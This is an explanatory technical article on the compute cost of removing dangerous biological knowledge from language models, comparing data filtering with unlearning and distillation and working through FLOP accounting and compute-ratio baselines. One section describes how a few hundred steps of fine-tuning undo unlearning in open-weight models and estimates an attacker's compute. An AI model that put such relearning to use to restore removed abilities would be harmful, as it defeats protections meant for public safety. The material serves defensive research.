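# Measuring the compute cost of safety in model training: filtering versus unlearning

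## Training compute, filtering and unlearning: the basics

A developer may want a large language model to lack some dangerous knowledge, such as laboratory methods that would help someone make a biological weapon, but to keep everything else. There are two main ways to do this. Filtering removes text on the unwanted subject from the data before training starts. Unlearning changes the model after it has learned the material. Both use compute, and a developer who must choose between them, or defend the choice to whoever pays, needs to know how much.

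Researchers usually state the compute cost of safety in training compute, the number of arithmetic operations it takes to train a model. They count these in floating-point operations, or FLOPs, where a single addition or multiplication is one FLOP. FLOP/s measures a processor's speed in FLOPs per second. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), one NVIDIA A100, an AI processor rated at 312 trillion FLOP/s, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOPs in a week.

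### What a training run costs

A language model consists of parameters, a large set of numbers that determine how it turns input into output. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the loss measures its error. The lower the probability it gave the token that actually came next, the higher the loss. The training program repeatedly makes small adjustments to the parameters to reduce the loss. Most of this work happens in pretraining, a long run over a very large, general collection of text. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, narrower set of examples. In 2024, Heim and Koessler estimated that fine-tuning usually takes about 1% as much compute as pretraining. The highest figure they knew of was 14%, excluding one small robotics model.

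Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, gave the estimate that much of the field still uses:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The 6 comes from matrix multiplication, which makes up nearly all the computation in a transformer, the design behind most language models. Training has a forward pass, in which the model turns input into a prediction, and a backward pass. For every token in the forward pass, the processor multiplies each parameter by an input number and adds the product to a running sum, which makes 2 FLOPs per parameter.

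To work out how to change the parameters, the backward pass calculates two results for each matrix: how the loss would respond to a change in each parameter, and how it would respond to a change in the matrix's inputs. The preceding layer needs the second result for its own calculation. Each result takes a multiplication as large as the one in the forward pass, so the backward pass takes 4 FLOPs per parameter per token. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, derives this in symbols. Let A hold the inputs for T tokens, B be a matrix of P × M parameters, Y = AB be the output, and L be the loss.

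| Calculation | Matrix product | FLOPs |
|---|---|---|
| Forward pass | AB | 2TPM |
| Backward pass, for the parameters | Aᵀ(∂L/∂Y) | 2TPM |
| Backward pass, for the inputs | (∂L/∂Y)Bᵀ | 2TPM |

The sum is 6TPM, and since PM is the number of parameters in the matrix, adding up all the matrices gives the rule.

For a model with 7 billion parameters trained on 550 billion tokens, the forward passes take 2 × (7 × 10⁹) × (5.5 × 10¹¹) = 7.7 × 10²¹ FLOPs. The backward passes take twice that, 1.54 × 10²², for a total of 2.31 × 10²² FLOPs. About 120 A100s could do this in a week at full rated speed, which real runs do not reach. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models of similar size, with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens to test the effects of filtering out text related to biological weapons.

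The rule is approximate, and its main omission is attention, the step in which a transformer compares the tokens of a passage with one another. These comparisons involve no parameters, so a parameter count misses them. For a typical layout, *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* puts the ratio of their compute to that of the rest of the model at the passage length divided by eight times the model's width (how many numbers represent each token inside the model). With passages of 2,048 tokens and a width of 4,096, the ratio is about 6%. With a width of about 8,000, the comparisons take as much compute as everything else at roughly 64,000 tokens. *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for methods of predicting how models improve with size, uses a longer formula with terms for attention and the output vocabulary, but keeps the factor of 6.

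A mixture-of-experts model uses only a fraction of its parameters on any one token, so the parameter count in the formula should be the number of active parameters, as in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026). The 2-to-1 ratio of backward to forward compute also has exceptions. Epoch AI, a research organisation, gives a ratio of 1 to 1 for a network's first layer, which has no earlier layer to pass anything back to, and up to 3 to 1 when batches are small. These exceptions make little difference for large language models.

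A bigger mistake is to count 6 FLOPs per parameter per token for work that only runs a model forward, which takes 2. This work includes using a classifier to sort documents into "keep" or "remove" and computing another model's predictions. Filtering and distillation both involve a lot of it.

### Filtering, unlearning and distillation

Filtering removes documents, or sometimes single tokens, on an unwanted subject from the data before training. O'Brien and colleagues began with a list of keywords. Documents containing two or more of them went to a small language model trained to classify whether the text was about the dangerous material. In their strictest version, they skipped the classifier and removed every document the keywords caught, 8.42% of the pretraining documents. They then trained for slightly more than one pass over the remaining data, so that the filtered models were trained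 on as many tokens as the unfiltered one. By the rule above, pretraining therefore took the same amount of compute, and the extra compute went into running the filter.

Unlearning changes a trained model's parameters so that the model loses, or at least hides, an unwanted ability. Most methods are forms of fine-tuning. One of the simplest, gradient difference, raises the model's loss on examples of the unwanted material while lowering it on other examples. Other methods scramble the model's internal activations when the unwanted subject comes up.

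An unlearning method needs two sets of examples. The forget set contains examples of the ability to remove, and the retain set contains examples of the abilities to keep. Both can be tiny compared with the pretraining data. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) says that standard methods need labelled data amounting to less than 0.01% of the pretraining data.

Filtered retraining means training a new model from scratch on data without the unwanted material. The new model never learns the unwanted ability, so researchers usually judge unlearning against it. Lee and colleagues call such a model an oracle. Their definition is based on perfect filtering, which no real filter achieves.

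In distillation, one model, the student, learns to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. The student is trained on the probabilities that the teacher assigns to every possible next token, which carry more information than the single token that actually came next. Developers use distillation to make small models that take less compute to run than the large ones they learn from. A student that starts from random parameters can learn only what the teacher's outputs reveal. If the teacher has been through unlearning first, the student may therefore not acquire knowledge that remains in the teacher but no longer appears in its outputs.

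### Why fine-tuning resistance matters

Some developers publish their model's weights (another word for parameters). Anyone can then download and change the model, and the developer cannot recall the copies. A developer who keeps the weights private can monitor the model's inputs and outputs and prevent outsiders from fine-tuning it. Neither defence is available once the weights are public. Protection then depends on fine-tuning resistance, which is how much further training on the removed subject someone needs to restore the model's ability.

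Matching outputs is a poor test of whether unlearning has removed an ability, because a model can answer like one that never had the ability and still relearn it quickly. Lee and colleagues showed this with a model of 100 million parameters trained on English and Korean, with Korean as the ability to remove. They fine-tuned it to copy an oracle, a model never trained on Korean, until the two models' outputs matched almost perfectly in both languages. When they then trained both on Korean text, the fine-tuned model relearned Korean much faster than the oracle learned it. A third model, which started from random parameters and copied the same oracle, was about as slow as the oracle. The original model was small and Korean made up half of its training data, so the result may not fully carry over to a narrow subject in a large model.

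O'Brien and colleagues report that a few hundred steps of fine-tuning or fewer consistently undo existing unlearning protections, while their filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text. By the 6 × parameters × tokens rule, that longer attack takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, which is roughly 1/1,800 of the model's pretraining compute, or 11 hours on a single A100 at full speed. So even against resistance that is strong by present standards, an attacker needs little compute, and would probably have more trouble finding 300 million tokens of suitable text.

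### Compute ratio and overhead

Two figures express the cost of a safety measure relative to ordinary training:

compute ratio = compute with the safety measure ÷ compute of the baseline

overhead = extra compute for the safety measure ÷ compute of the baseline

Suppose the developer of the 7-billion-parameter model uses 2.31 × 10²⁰ FLOPs to run a filter, and the baseline is the same training run without one. The overhead is 1% and the compute ratio is 1.01. (O'Brien and colleagues estimated an overhead of 0.83% for their own classifier.) A different baseline can give a very different ratio for the same work. Lee and colleagues divide the training steps of their unlearning method by those of filtered retraining, so a ratio below 1 in their paper means that unlearning took fewer steps than retraining from scratch. Their ratio excludes the compute used to train the original model.

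Compute became the common unit for such figures largely because it is easy to count, since the rule uses only two numbers and a developer knows both before training begins. A compute figure is also comparable across kinds of hardware, whereas the work done in a GPU-hour depends on the chip. An H100, rated at 989 trillion FLOP/s, can do about three times as much work in an hour as an A100. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) reports calculated FLOPs instead of measured processor time, to compare models of different sizes and training lengths on one scale. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, writes total compute as the actual combined speed of all the processors multiplied by the seconds they run, so dividing compute by that speed gives the time. On H100s working at half their rated speed, the example model takes about 13,000 GPU-hours.

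Developers also had training compute figures available. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, already listed them for several models. Training compute now also matters legally, because the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) use 10²³ FLOPs as part of the test for whether a model counts as general-purpose under the EU's AI Act. The example model would use about a quarter of that. The threshold still applied in July 2026, according to *EU AI Act News* (2026), a bulletin from the law firm Mayer Brown. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers who break the rules.

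Providers may estimate their compute from the 6 × parameters × tokens rule or from processor use, and the European Commission accepts an error of up to 30%. Even with that error, a developer can usefully estimate a filter's overhead by counting the filter's own compute directly. If the estimated overhead is 1% and the baseline is off by 30%, the true overhead lies between about 0.8% and 1.4%. If the developer instead subtracted one rough total from another, the error could be much larger than the overhead. The Commission's list of what to count is a bigger problem for measuring the compute cost of safety. It lets providers leave out model evaluations and the training of a teacher used in distillation, and a developer may need both to remove a dangerous ability.

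### Unlearning for privacy and unlearning for safety

People use the word unlearning for two different aims, and success means something different in each. The older aim is deletion. Someone asks a company to erase their records, or a publisher objects to the use of its books, and the company wants a model that acts as if it had never seen them. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, state the standard formally. Let D be the training data and F the exact records to delete. Then unlearning succeeds if

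difference(unlearned model, model retrained on D without F) ≤ τ

where τ is a small tolerance. Because training is partly random, the comparison is between the whole range of models that each procedure could produce. With exact unlearning the two ranges are identical.

Unlearning for safety aims to remove an ability from a model. In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) ask that the model no longer show or retain the knowledge or behaviour that the forget set illustrates, and that it perform as well as before on everything unrelated. The forget set is only a sample of that knowledge or behaviour, and it need not come from the training data.

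The same model can meet one standard and fail the other. Suppose a deleted document contained a dangerous recipe that also appears elsewhere in the data. A model retrained without the document would still learn the recipe, so an unlearned model that recites it meets the privacy standard but fails the safety one. For the reverse case, Yoon and colleagues imagine a company that trained a model on mathematical solutions it had no right to use. If the model afterwards refuses those problems but keeps the general skill it gained from them, the data still influences it, however well the refusals work.

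Barez and colleagues consider privacy the most workable use of unlearning, because the developer can identify the records to remove. Abilities have no clear boundaries, since a model may reconstruct a dangerous procedure from harmless chemistry that nobody wanted to remove. Removing that chemistry as well would hurt people who use it legitimately.

Yoon and colleagues would reserve the word "unlearning" for deletion and call the safety work suppression, editing or alignment, depending on the method. Safety researchers mostly still call it unlearning, which Yoon and colleagues accept as a reasonable compromise if authors add a qualifier and say exactly what they guarantee. For deletion, filtered retraining defines success, so it is also the obvious baseline for comparing compute. A developer worried about weapons has no such standard, because a filtered model that can still work out how to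 make one is not good enough, while an unlearned model that differs from the filtered model in harmless ways may be acceptable.

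## Choosing the baseline for a compute ratio

Published compute ratios for filtering and unlearning use three different denominators: the compute for the ordinary training run without the safety measure, the compute for a filtered retraining, and the compute an undefended model would need to reach the same loss. Depending on the denominator, the same work can have a ratio of 70% or 170%.

### The three denominators

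Dividing by the ordinary run gives

ordinary-run ratio = total compute with the safety measure ÷ compute of the ordinary run

A developer needs this ratio for budgeting because it is the proportion by which the measure raises the total. The 0.83% overhead that O'Brien and colleagues estimated for their filter is one example. EU rules also divide by an ordinary run. A company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model may legally become its provider if the modification takes more than one-third of the original training compute, according to the law firm WilmerHale's summary, *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025).

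Dividing by a filtered retraining gives

retraining ratio = compute used after the first run ÷ compute of a filtered retraining

The compute needed to retrain from scratch is a suitable baseline for a developer who already has a model with the unwanted ability and wants to know whether changing it takes less compute than starting again. Lee and colleagues make this comparison in a post about their method.

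"Retraining" needs a definition, however. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) reports 32.5 minutes for unlearning on Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, against about 18.5 hours for "full-parameter retraining", a factor of 34. The 18.5 hours can hardly cover a new pretraining run and more likely went on fine-tuning every parameter of the existing model. O'Brien and colleagues needed about 15,600 H100 GPU-hours to pretrain a slightly smaller model, which would take about 850 GPUs to finish in 18.5 hours. If the unlearning ran on one GPU, that pretraining run would use nearly 29,000 times as much compute.

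*Learning with Unlearning* (2026) uses retraining from scratch as its baseline, which is practical because its models are small image classifiers. On one set of images, retraining took 701 seconds and the paper's method took 60, a retraining ratio of about 0.09.

The last denominator takes the quality of the finished model into account:

matched-loss ratio = compute with the safety measure ÷ compute at which an undefended model reaches the same loss

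If a protected model trains with 100 units of compute and ends at a loss that an undefended model reaches after 95, the ratio is 100 ÷ 95, or about 1.05. When the protected run and the baseline have the same budget, as here, this ratio is the compute slowdown, and the 5% of compute that gave no improvement in loss is the compute penalty. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) tested a method called SGTM, which confines unwanted knowledge to a small part of the model during training and then deletes that part. The paper gives the penalty on general knowledge as 5% in some places and 6% in others.

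The compute ratio comes from attempts to measure progress in AI. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) used it to express the benefit of an improvement as the extra training compute that would have helped as much. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) defines the gain as a function f(C), where the new method needs C/f(C) of compute to match the old method at C. The gain can change with scale, so a ratio measured on a small model may not hold for a large one. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) found that the slowdown from filtering out medical text grew with model size, reaching a factor of more than 7,000 at 1.8 billion parameters.

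The 7,000-fold slowdown is a benefit, because it measures how much worse the model became at the subject its developers wanted to remove. To measure cost, developers should use the loss on the abilities they wanted to keep. The same result can be reported as a 7,000-fold slowdown or as 0.014% of the baseline compute, so it also helps to check which figure is the denominator.

The full compute ratio for a safety measure is its direct overhead factor multiplied by its slowdown on retained abilities. If a filter uses 1 unit of compute, and the 100-unit training run after it reaches the level an undefended model would reach with 95 units, the ratio is 1.01 × (100 ÷ 95), or about 1.06.

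### A worked example

In this example, a developer's ordinary training run uses 100 units of compute. Filtering the data uses 1 unit. Light unlearning, a short fine-tuning run on the finished model, uses 0.1. Unlearning followed by distillation into a new model uses 70. Retraining on filtered data uses another 100, not counting the filtering.

| Measure | Extra compute | Ordinary-run ratio | Retraining ratio |
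|---|---|---|---|
| Filter, then train | 1 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| Train, then light unlearning | 0.1 | 1.001 | 0.001 |
| Train, then unlearning and distillation | 70 | 1.70 | 0.70 |

For the two unlearning methods, the conversion is

ordinary-run ratio = 1 + retraining ratio × (compute of retraining ÷ compute of the ordinary run)

The 1 stands for the first run, which the retraining ratio leaves out. So "70% of the compute of retraining" means a total of about 170 units from the start of training to the finished model. Including the filter's compute in the retraining baseline raises the denominator to 101 and lowers the ratio only slightly, to 0.69.

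### Sunk cost

A sunk cost is one the developer has already incurred and cannot recover, so it should not affect what to do next. The first run is a sunk cost only if the developer decides after completing it.

Before any training, filtering the data and training on it would take 101 units of compute in total, compared with 170 for training unfiltered and then unlearning with distillation. Once a developer has used 100 units on an unfiltered run, filtering takes another 101 because it means training again, while unlearning with distillation takes only another 70. Light unlearning takes little compute at either point, but its poor resistance to fine-tuning may rule it out.

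Adding the first run's compute to both options raises the ratio between them from 0.69 (70/101) to 0.85 (170/201), but the difference stays at 31 units. The difference is therefore the safer figure to quote for a decision made after the first run.

In the discussion under the post by Lee and colleagues, one of them described the method as mostly a way to respond to an ability found after training rather than prevent it. The retraining ratio fits that use, but it would mislead a developer who already knows what to remove and hasn't yet trained the model.

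Sometimes the developer also wants the unfiltered model, perhaps for vetted biologists. Every plan then includes the unfiltered run, and training a filtered model for everyone else takes another 101 units of compute. Shilov and colleagues point out that SGTM can produce both versions from one run, so two runs would be the natural baseline for it. But in their default setup, the full version was poor at biology, with a compute penalty of 85% before they deleted anything. A looser setup reduced this to 30%.

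The developer may also have already planned to distill the model. In that case, if the unlearning step takes 0.1 units of the 70, the ordinary plan uses 169.9 units and safety adds only 0.1.

### What to hold equal

A compute ratio means little unless filtering and unlearning produce comparable models. The models should match in size, number of training tokens, and final quality on the abilities they are meant to keep, and both compute totals should count the same stages of training.

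Model size is the simplest factor. A student with half the parameters takes about half the compute per token. If the developer distils into a smaller student and divides the compute used by the compute needed to retrain at full size, the ratio will include a saving that training a smaller filtered model would also have achieved.

The method in *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) trains on filtered data and, after every 50 ordinary steps, takes one step that raises the model's loss on medical text. Glarou and Jaggi pretrained all models of a given size for the same number of ordinary steps. They also gave RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles activations, as many medical tokens as their own method used. The extra steps still add about 2% to the compute if the batches are the same size.

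Equal quality is harder to arrange. Glarou and Jaggi also compared their method, DETER, with filtering individual tokens, and set the token filter's strength so that both methods had the same general loss in the smallest models. In the largest models, with adjusted settings, they matched less closely. General loss exceeded the unfiltered model's by 0.06 for both token filtering and RMU, but by only 0.01 for DETER.

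The two runs in a compute ratio may stop at different levels of quality, which is easy to miss. Lee and colleagues generally stopped distillation once the student reached 95% of the teacher's performance on retained abilities, while the filtered retraining in the denominator of their ratio ran to the end. The last few percent of quality can take a large share of a run's compute. In a test on removing Spanish from a model trained on simple English and Spanish stories, Shilov and colleagues' finished SGTM model was about as good at English as a filtered model 80% of the way through training. The filtered model's full run was also shorter than SGTM's because it skipped the Spanish text, so SGTM needed more than 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 times as much compute to reach the same quality in English.

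A denominator can also be too small because the baseline model was trained too little. In the comments on Lee and colleagues' post, a reader who had expected full distillation to take something like 10% of the compute of retraining was surprised that it took about as much. One author guessed that they might have undertrained the original models, and another advised against treating the percentages as hard numbers. If proper training in the worked example took 200 units instead of 100, the 70-unit method's retraining ratio would fall from 0.7 to 0.35.

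The quality to match depends on the aim. For deletion, the target is the retrained model's quality, even if that model is less capable than the original, as Yoon and colleagues accept. For safety, the target is usually the original model's quality on everything except the dangerous ability.

The choice of which training stages to include in the baseline matters because pretraining is rarely the last one. Developers often continue with fine-tuning on example answers, and then with reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* counts the compute for each stage separately. For reinforcement learning, it estimates 10 FLOPs per parameter for every token generated: 2 for the forward pass that generates the answers, 2 for a forward pass through a reference copy of the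 model, and 6 for a full training pass.

Suppose these later stages take 20 units of compute. A filtered retraining has to repeat them, so its total rises to 120 units and the retraining ratio of the 70-unit method falls to 70 ÷ 120 = 0.58. If the distilled model also has to repeat them, the ratio is 90 ÷ 120 = 0.75. Heim and Koessler wrote in 2024 that no standard method existed for measuring training compute. They also noted that scaling laws, the fitted curves that relate compute to performance, are based on pretraining compute alone. A matched-loss ratio based on such a curve therefore omits the later stages.

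### Replacing the removed text or training on less

After filtering, a developer can replace the removed tokens with other text or train on fewer tokens. Suppose the filter removes 8% of the tokens. If they are replaced, training still takes 100 units of compute and the ordinary-run ratio is 1.01. If they are not, training takes 92 units, the total with filtering is 93 and the ratio is 0.93, so filtering appears to save compute. Retraining on the filtered data also takes 92 units instead of 100, which raises the retraining ratio of the 70-unit method from 0.70 to 0.76.

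The two conventions produce different models. If the removed text is replaced, the model trains on about 9% more text of the kind the filter keeps than the unfiltered model did, and it may end up better at those subjects. If the removed text is not replaced, the model trains only on the part of the original text that the filter kept.

O'Brien and colleagues replaced the documents they removed. In one version, they replaced those removed from the last stage of training with documents that the keyword list had flagged but the classifier had then cleared, which kept the share of scientific text about the same.

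Shilov and colleagues used both conventions. In their Wikipedia experiment, the filtered models trained for as many steps as the unfiltered one. Removing biology gave a compute penalty of −10% on general knowledge, meaning that an unfiltered model would have needed 10% more compute to do as well. Also removing medicine, chemistry and environmental science gave −15%. But the filtered models did worse on those three neighbouring subjects, with a penalty of 7% when only biology was removed and 67% when all four subjects were. A single average over all retained subjects could hide this loss.

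In the story experiment, the filtered models trained only on the text the filter kept. Wrongly removing harmless text therefore shortens the training run, so a worse filter can have a lower compute ratio.

Token-level filtering does not fit neatly into either convention. Rathi and Radford either left the medical tokens in place but stopped the model from learning to predict them, or replaced each one with a placeholder. Training still processes every position in the text, so it uses about the full 100 units of compute even though the model learns from fewer tokens.

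### Reporting a ratio

The unit of measurement can also change the ratio. *DAiSy* (2026) describes a way of selecting data during pretraining. One of the method's calculations takes 19.9% of the compute of a training step but runs only on every fourth step, so its overhead over the whole run is about 5%. Loading stored data for the same method takes time but no FLOPs. Clock time can be imprecise, however. *Learning with Unlearning* reports timings from a processor running three jobs at once and treats them as accurate only to an order of magnitude.

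Even a ratio in FLOPs depends on how the developer counts the baseline. O'Brien and colleagues measured about 8.32 FLOPs per parameter per token for their training runs. This is higher than the usual factor of 6, mainly because they repeated some forward calculations to save memory. With a factor of 6, their filter's overhead would be 1.16% instead of 0.83%.

Anyone reporting a ratio should therefore state five things, shown here for the 70-unit method:

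| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Numerator | Unlearning and distillation, 70 units, without the first run |
| Denominator | Filtered retraining with the removed text replaced, 100 units, without the filter |
| Unit | FLOPs, including the teacher's forward passes during distillation |
| Stages included | Pretraining and distillation, with no later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning |
| Quality at which training stopped | Both models at the same loss on retained text |

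## Counting the compute that filtering uses

O'Brien and colleagues give the fullest public account of a safety filter's compute, listing the FLOPs for each job. The filter used 2.62 × 10²⁰ FLOPs in total, or 0.83% of the compute for one training run. It took about 18% as many GPU-hours as training.

### How the filter works

O'Brien and colleagues started with 24,453 scientific papers about the unwanted biology from the makers of WMDP, a public multiple-choice test of knowledge related to weapons of mass destruction. They gave 15,231 of these papers to Llama 3.3 70B, an open model with 70 billion parameters, and had it extract scientific terms that rarely appear in ordinary text. In a second pass, they used Llama to check whether each term was relevant to biological risk on its own. They then dropped terms that were too common in general biology papers, leaving 6,178 terms.

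A program searched all 499 million training documents for these terms, using string matching that runs on CPUs without a GPU. About 91% of the documents contained too few of the terms to need further checking. The other 43 million went to a classifier.

The classifier was a fine-tuned version of ModernBERT-Large, a public model with 395 million parameters that processes a whole passage at once instead of predicting the next token. It was trained on 198,184 labelled documents to estimate the probability that a text was about the unwanted subject. It accepts at most 8,192 tokens at a time, so O'Brien and colleagues split longer documents into chunks and removed a document if any chunk scored above 0.0105. A document could therefore be removed because one chunk had just over a 1% estimated probability of being about the subject.

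How much text the filter removed depended on the classifier's threshold and the training stage. Training began with 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens with a larger share of scientific and instructional text, a stage known as annealing.

| Version of the filter | Removed from the main stage | Removed from annealing |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords alone | 8.42% of documents | 9.36% of documents |
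| Keywords alone in the main stage, keywords and classifier in annealing | 8.42% | 4.96% |
| Keywords and classifier throughout, threshold 0.5 | 0.94% | 2.02% |

The strictest filter uses only keywords and needs the least compute because it runs no classifier. Nearly all the compute counted here therefore goes to keeping harmless documents that happen to contain the keywords. Many harmless documents contain them because the list includes terms such as "bioinformatics" and "inactivated vaccine".

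A filter's recall is the share of unwanted documents that it catches, and its precision is the share of caught documents that are unwanted. On a test set of labelled papers, the keyword list had a recall of 98% and a precision of 58%. When O'Brien and colleagues added web documents that Llama had labelled, recall stayed at 98% and precision fell to 44%.

Both figures probably overstate how well the keyword list works. More than a third of the test documents were unwanted, and the share in ordinary web text is far smaller, so more of the documents the list catches there will be false alarms. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier removed 0.94% of the main-stage documents, out of the 8.42% that the keywords had caught, which suggests that only roughly one in nine of the caught documents was on the unwanted subject. The recall figure doesn't account for unwanted web documents that the keywords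 missed, because Llama had labelled only web documents that the keywords had already caught. O'Brien and colleagues give no precision or recall for the classifier.

### The cost of each job

The ledger covers the most expensive version, which uses the classifier in both stages of training.

| Job | FLOPs | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling documents with Llama 3.3 70B | 4.45 × 10¹⁹ | 17% |
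| Generating synthetic documents with Llama 3.3 70B | 1.33 × 10²⁰ | 51% |
| Training the classifier | 6.08 × 10¹⁸ | 2% |
| Classifying main-stage documents | 6.92 × 10¹⁹ | 27% |
| Classifying annealing documents | 7.77 × 10¹⁸ | 3% |
| Total | 2.62 × 10²⁰ | 100% |

O'Brien and colleagues put the training run at 3.14 × 10²² FLOPs, which makes the filtering overhead 0.83%. If the classifier runs only on the annealing documents, filtering uses 1.92 × 10²⁰ FLOPs and the overhead falls to 0.61%.

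The ledger lists the first job as "distillation", which apparently means using Llama to label about 75,000 web documents for training the classifier. The entry of 4.45 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs is consistent with this. At 2 FLOPs per parameter per token, it would let a 70-billion-parameter model process 318 million tokens, or about 4,200 per document, including the instructions.

The synthetic documents were papers rewritten as lecture transcripts, exams and articles. Without them, the classifier would have learned mostly from scientific papers and might have missed the same material in other forms. Producing them took half of the total compute, but the sources are inconsistent about which model was used. The ledger and a blog post about the work by O'Brien and colleagues list Llama 3.3 70B, while the paper's description of the method lists Llama 3.1 8B, which is about one-ninth the size. If the smaller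 model processed the same number of tokens, this entry would shrink to about 1.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs and the filter's overhead to 0.46%.

O'Brien and colleagues left out all CPU work, including the keyword search, because they considered it to use very little compute next to GPU work. They also left out the compute others had used to pretrain Llama and ModernBERT. That is reasonable for a developer who can download both, but someone who had to build an equivalent classifier from scratch would need more compute. They don't list keyword extraction separately either. If Llama processed 10,000 tokens for each of the 15,231 papers, extraction would add about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, or 0.07% of training compute.

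None of these changes is large enough to move the overhead far from 1%.

### Fixed and running costs

Building the classifier took about 70% of the total, or 1.84 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. This includes the compute for labels, synthetic documents and training, and it stays the same however much text the developer filters. The other 30%, 7.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, went into running documents through the classifier, and it grows with the amount of text.

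A short formula gives the running cost as a share of training compute. Let P be the number of parameters in the model, D the number of training tokens, Pc the number of parameters in the classifier, and s the share of tokens that the classifier scans. The classifier only runs forward, at 2 FLOPs per parameter per token, while training takes 6. So

running overhead = (2 × Pc × s × D) ÷ (6 × P × D) = s × Pc ÷ (3 × P)

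The ratio of scanning compute to training compute is the same however many tokens the model trains on, because doubling the text doubles both. The ratio depends only on the size of the classifier, the size of the model and the share of the text scanned.

O'Brien and colleagues do not state s, but the ledger implies it. A classifier with 395 million parameters can scan about 97 billion tokens with 7.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, which is 18% of the 550 billion in training. That is twice the share of documents that the keywords caught, so those documents were probably about twice as long as the average. This makes sense, because a long document has more chances to contain two of the terms. (The true share would be lower if the FLOP count includes padding, the blank tokens that bring short texts up to a standard length.)

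With these values, the running overhead for the 6.86-billion-parameter model is 0.18 × 395 million ÷ (3 × 6.86 billion), or about 0.34%. Without the keyword list, the classifier would have scanned everything, raising the running overhead to 1.9%. The keyword list is a string search that uses negligible compute, so it reduced the scanning compute by more than four-fifths.

The table shows how much compute the same filter would use for models of other sizes. Every row except the one for O'Brien and colleagues' model is based on an assumed 20 training tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb for getting the lowest loss from a given amount of compute. Training compute in every row is 6 FLOPs per parameter per token.

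| Model parameters | Training tokens | Running overhead | Fixed overhead | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 2.3% | 153% | 155% |
| 6.86 billion | 550 billion | 0.34% | 0.81% | 1.2% |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.033% | 0.031% | 0.06% |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.0033% | 0.0003% | 0.004% |

As a share of training compute, the running overhead is inversely proportional to model size. The fixed overhead falls faster as models grow, because larger models also train on more tokens, so ten times the parameters means about a hundred times the training compute. For a small research model, building this filter would take more compute than the training run.

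For a mixture-of-experts model, P is the number of active parameters. A model that uses 35 billion of its 700 billion parameters on each token would have a running overhead of 0.07%, about twenty times the figure in the table's last row.

A developer who trains several models can also divide the filter's compute among them. The filter only has to process a collection of text once, so if ten equal training runs used that text, each would account for a tenth of the filtering compute. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models on filtered data but counted all the filtering compute toward one run.

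The table assumes that one classifier is good enough for every model, which may not be true. Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous ability from the few examples a filter misses. They also note that their labels came from models far more capable than the ones they trained, and that labeling models with such a lead are harder to find as the trained models grow. If a developer has to enlarge the classifier in proportion to the model, Pc ÷ P stays constant and the running overhead does not fall.

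### The same filter in GPU-hours

O'Brien and colleagues report in a footnote that the complete filtering run took about 1.5 days on 80 H100s. That is about 2,880 GPU-hours (1.5 × 24 × 80), compared with 15,632 for training.

| Unit | Filter | Training | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOPs, training at 8.32 per parameter per token | 2.62 × 10²⁰ | 3.14 × 10²² | 0.83% |
| FLOPs, training at 6 per parameter per token | 2.62 × 10²⁰ | 2.26 × 10²² | 1.2% |
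| GPU-hours | 2,880 | 15,632 | 18% |

Only the first overhead is O'Brien and colleagues' own. The other two are recalculations from the figures they published.

The first two rows differ mainly in whether the training compute includes the forward calculations that O'Brien and colleagues repeated to save memory. The factor of 6 leaves these out and is better for comparisons with other papers because most of them use it.

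The gap between FLOPs and GPU-hours arises because the GPUs ran much slower during filtering than during training. In training, each GPU averaged 558 trillion FLOP/s, or 56% of its rated speed. At that speed, the 7.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs of classification would have taken 38 GPU-hours. Filtering used 2,880 GPU-hours, which gives an average of about 7 trillion FLOP/s, less than 1% of the rated speed. Even if the 1.5 days also included running Llama and training the classifier, the GPUs averaged less than 3% of their rated speed.

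O'Brien and colleagues do not explain this, but several causes are plausible. The keyword search runs on CPUs, and if the 1.5 days include it, the GPUs may have sat idle while it ran. Reading and splitting up half a billion documents also takes time without using many FLOPs. A small classifier does not easily keep a large GPU busy, especially when the texts are short and vary in length. The number format may also have slowed the work. They trained the classifier with 32-bit numbers and may have run it the same way, and an H100 handles these more slowly than the 16-bit numbers they used for the language model.

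Measurements from another kind of filtering also support this. *Let Training Guide Selection* (2026) describes a method that scores synthetic images while training an image classifier and keeps the useful ones. The scoring added negligible arithmetic, and most of the extra time went into moving data through memory and synchronising the processors.

Much of the 18% therefore looks avoidable. A developer could run the keyword search on machines without GPUs, then send only the 43 million remaining documents to a few GPUs in well-packed batches. At 10% of rated speed, the classification would take about 216 GPU-hours, or 1.4% of training. The 0.83% figure is too low for a budget because no real filter runs as efficiently as a training job. A developer who doesn't try to make the filter more efficient might use 18%.

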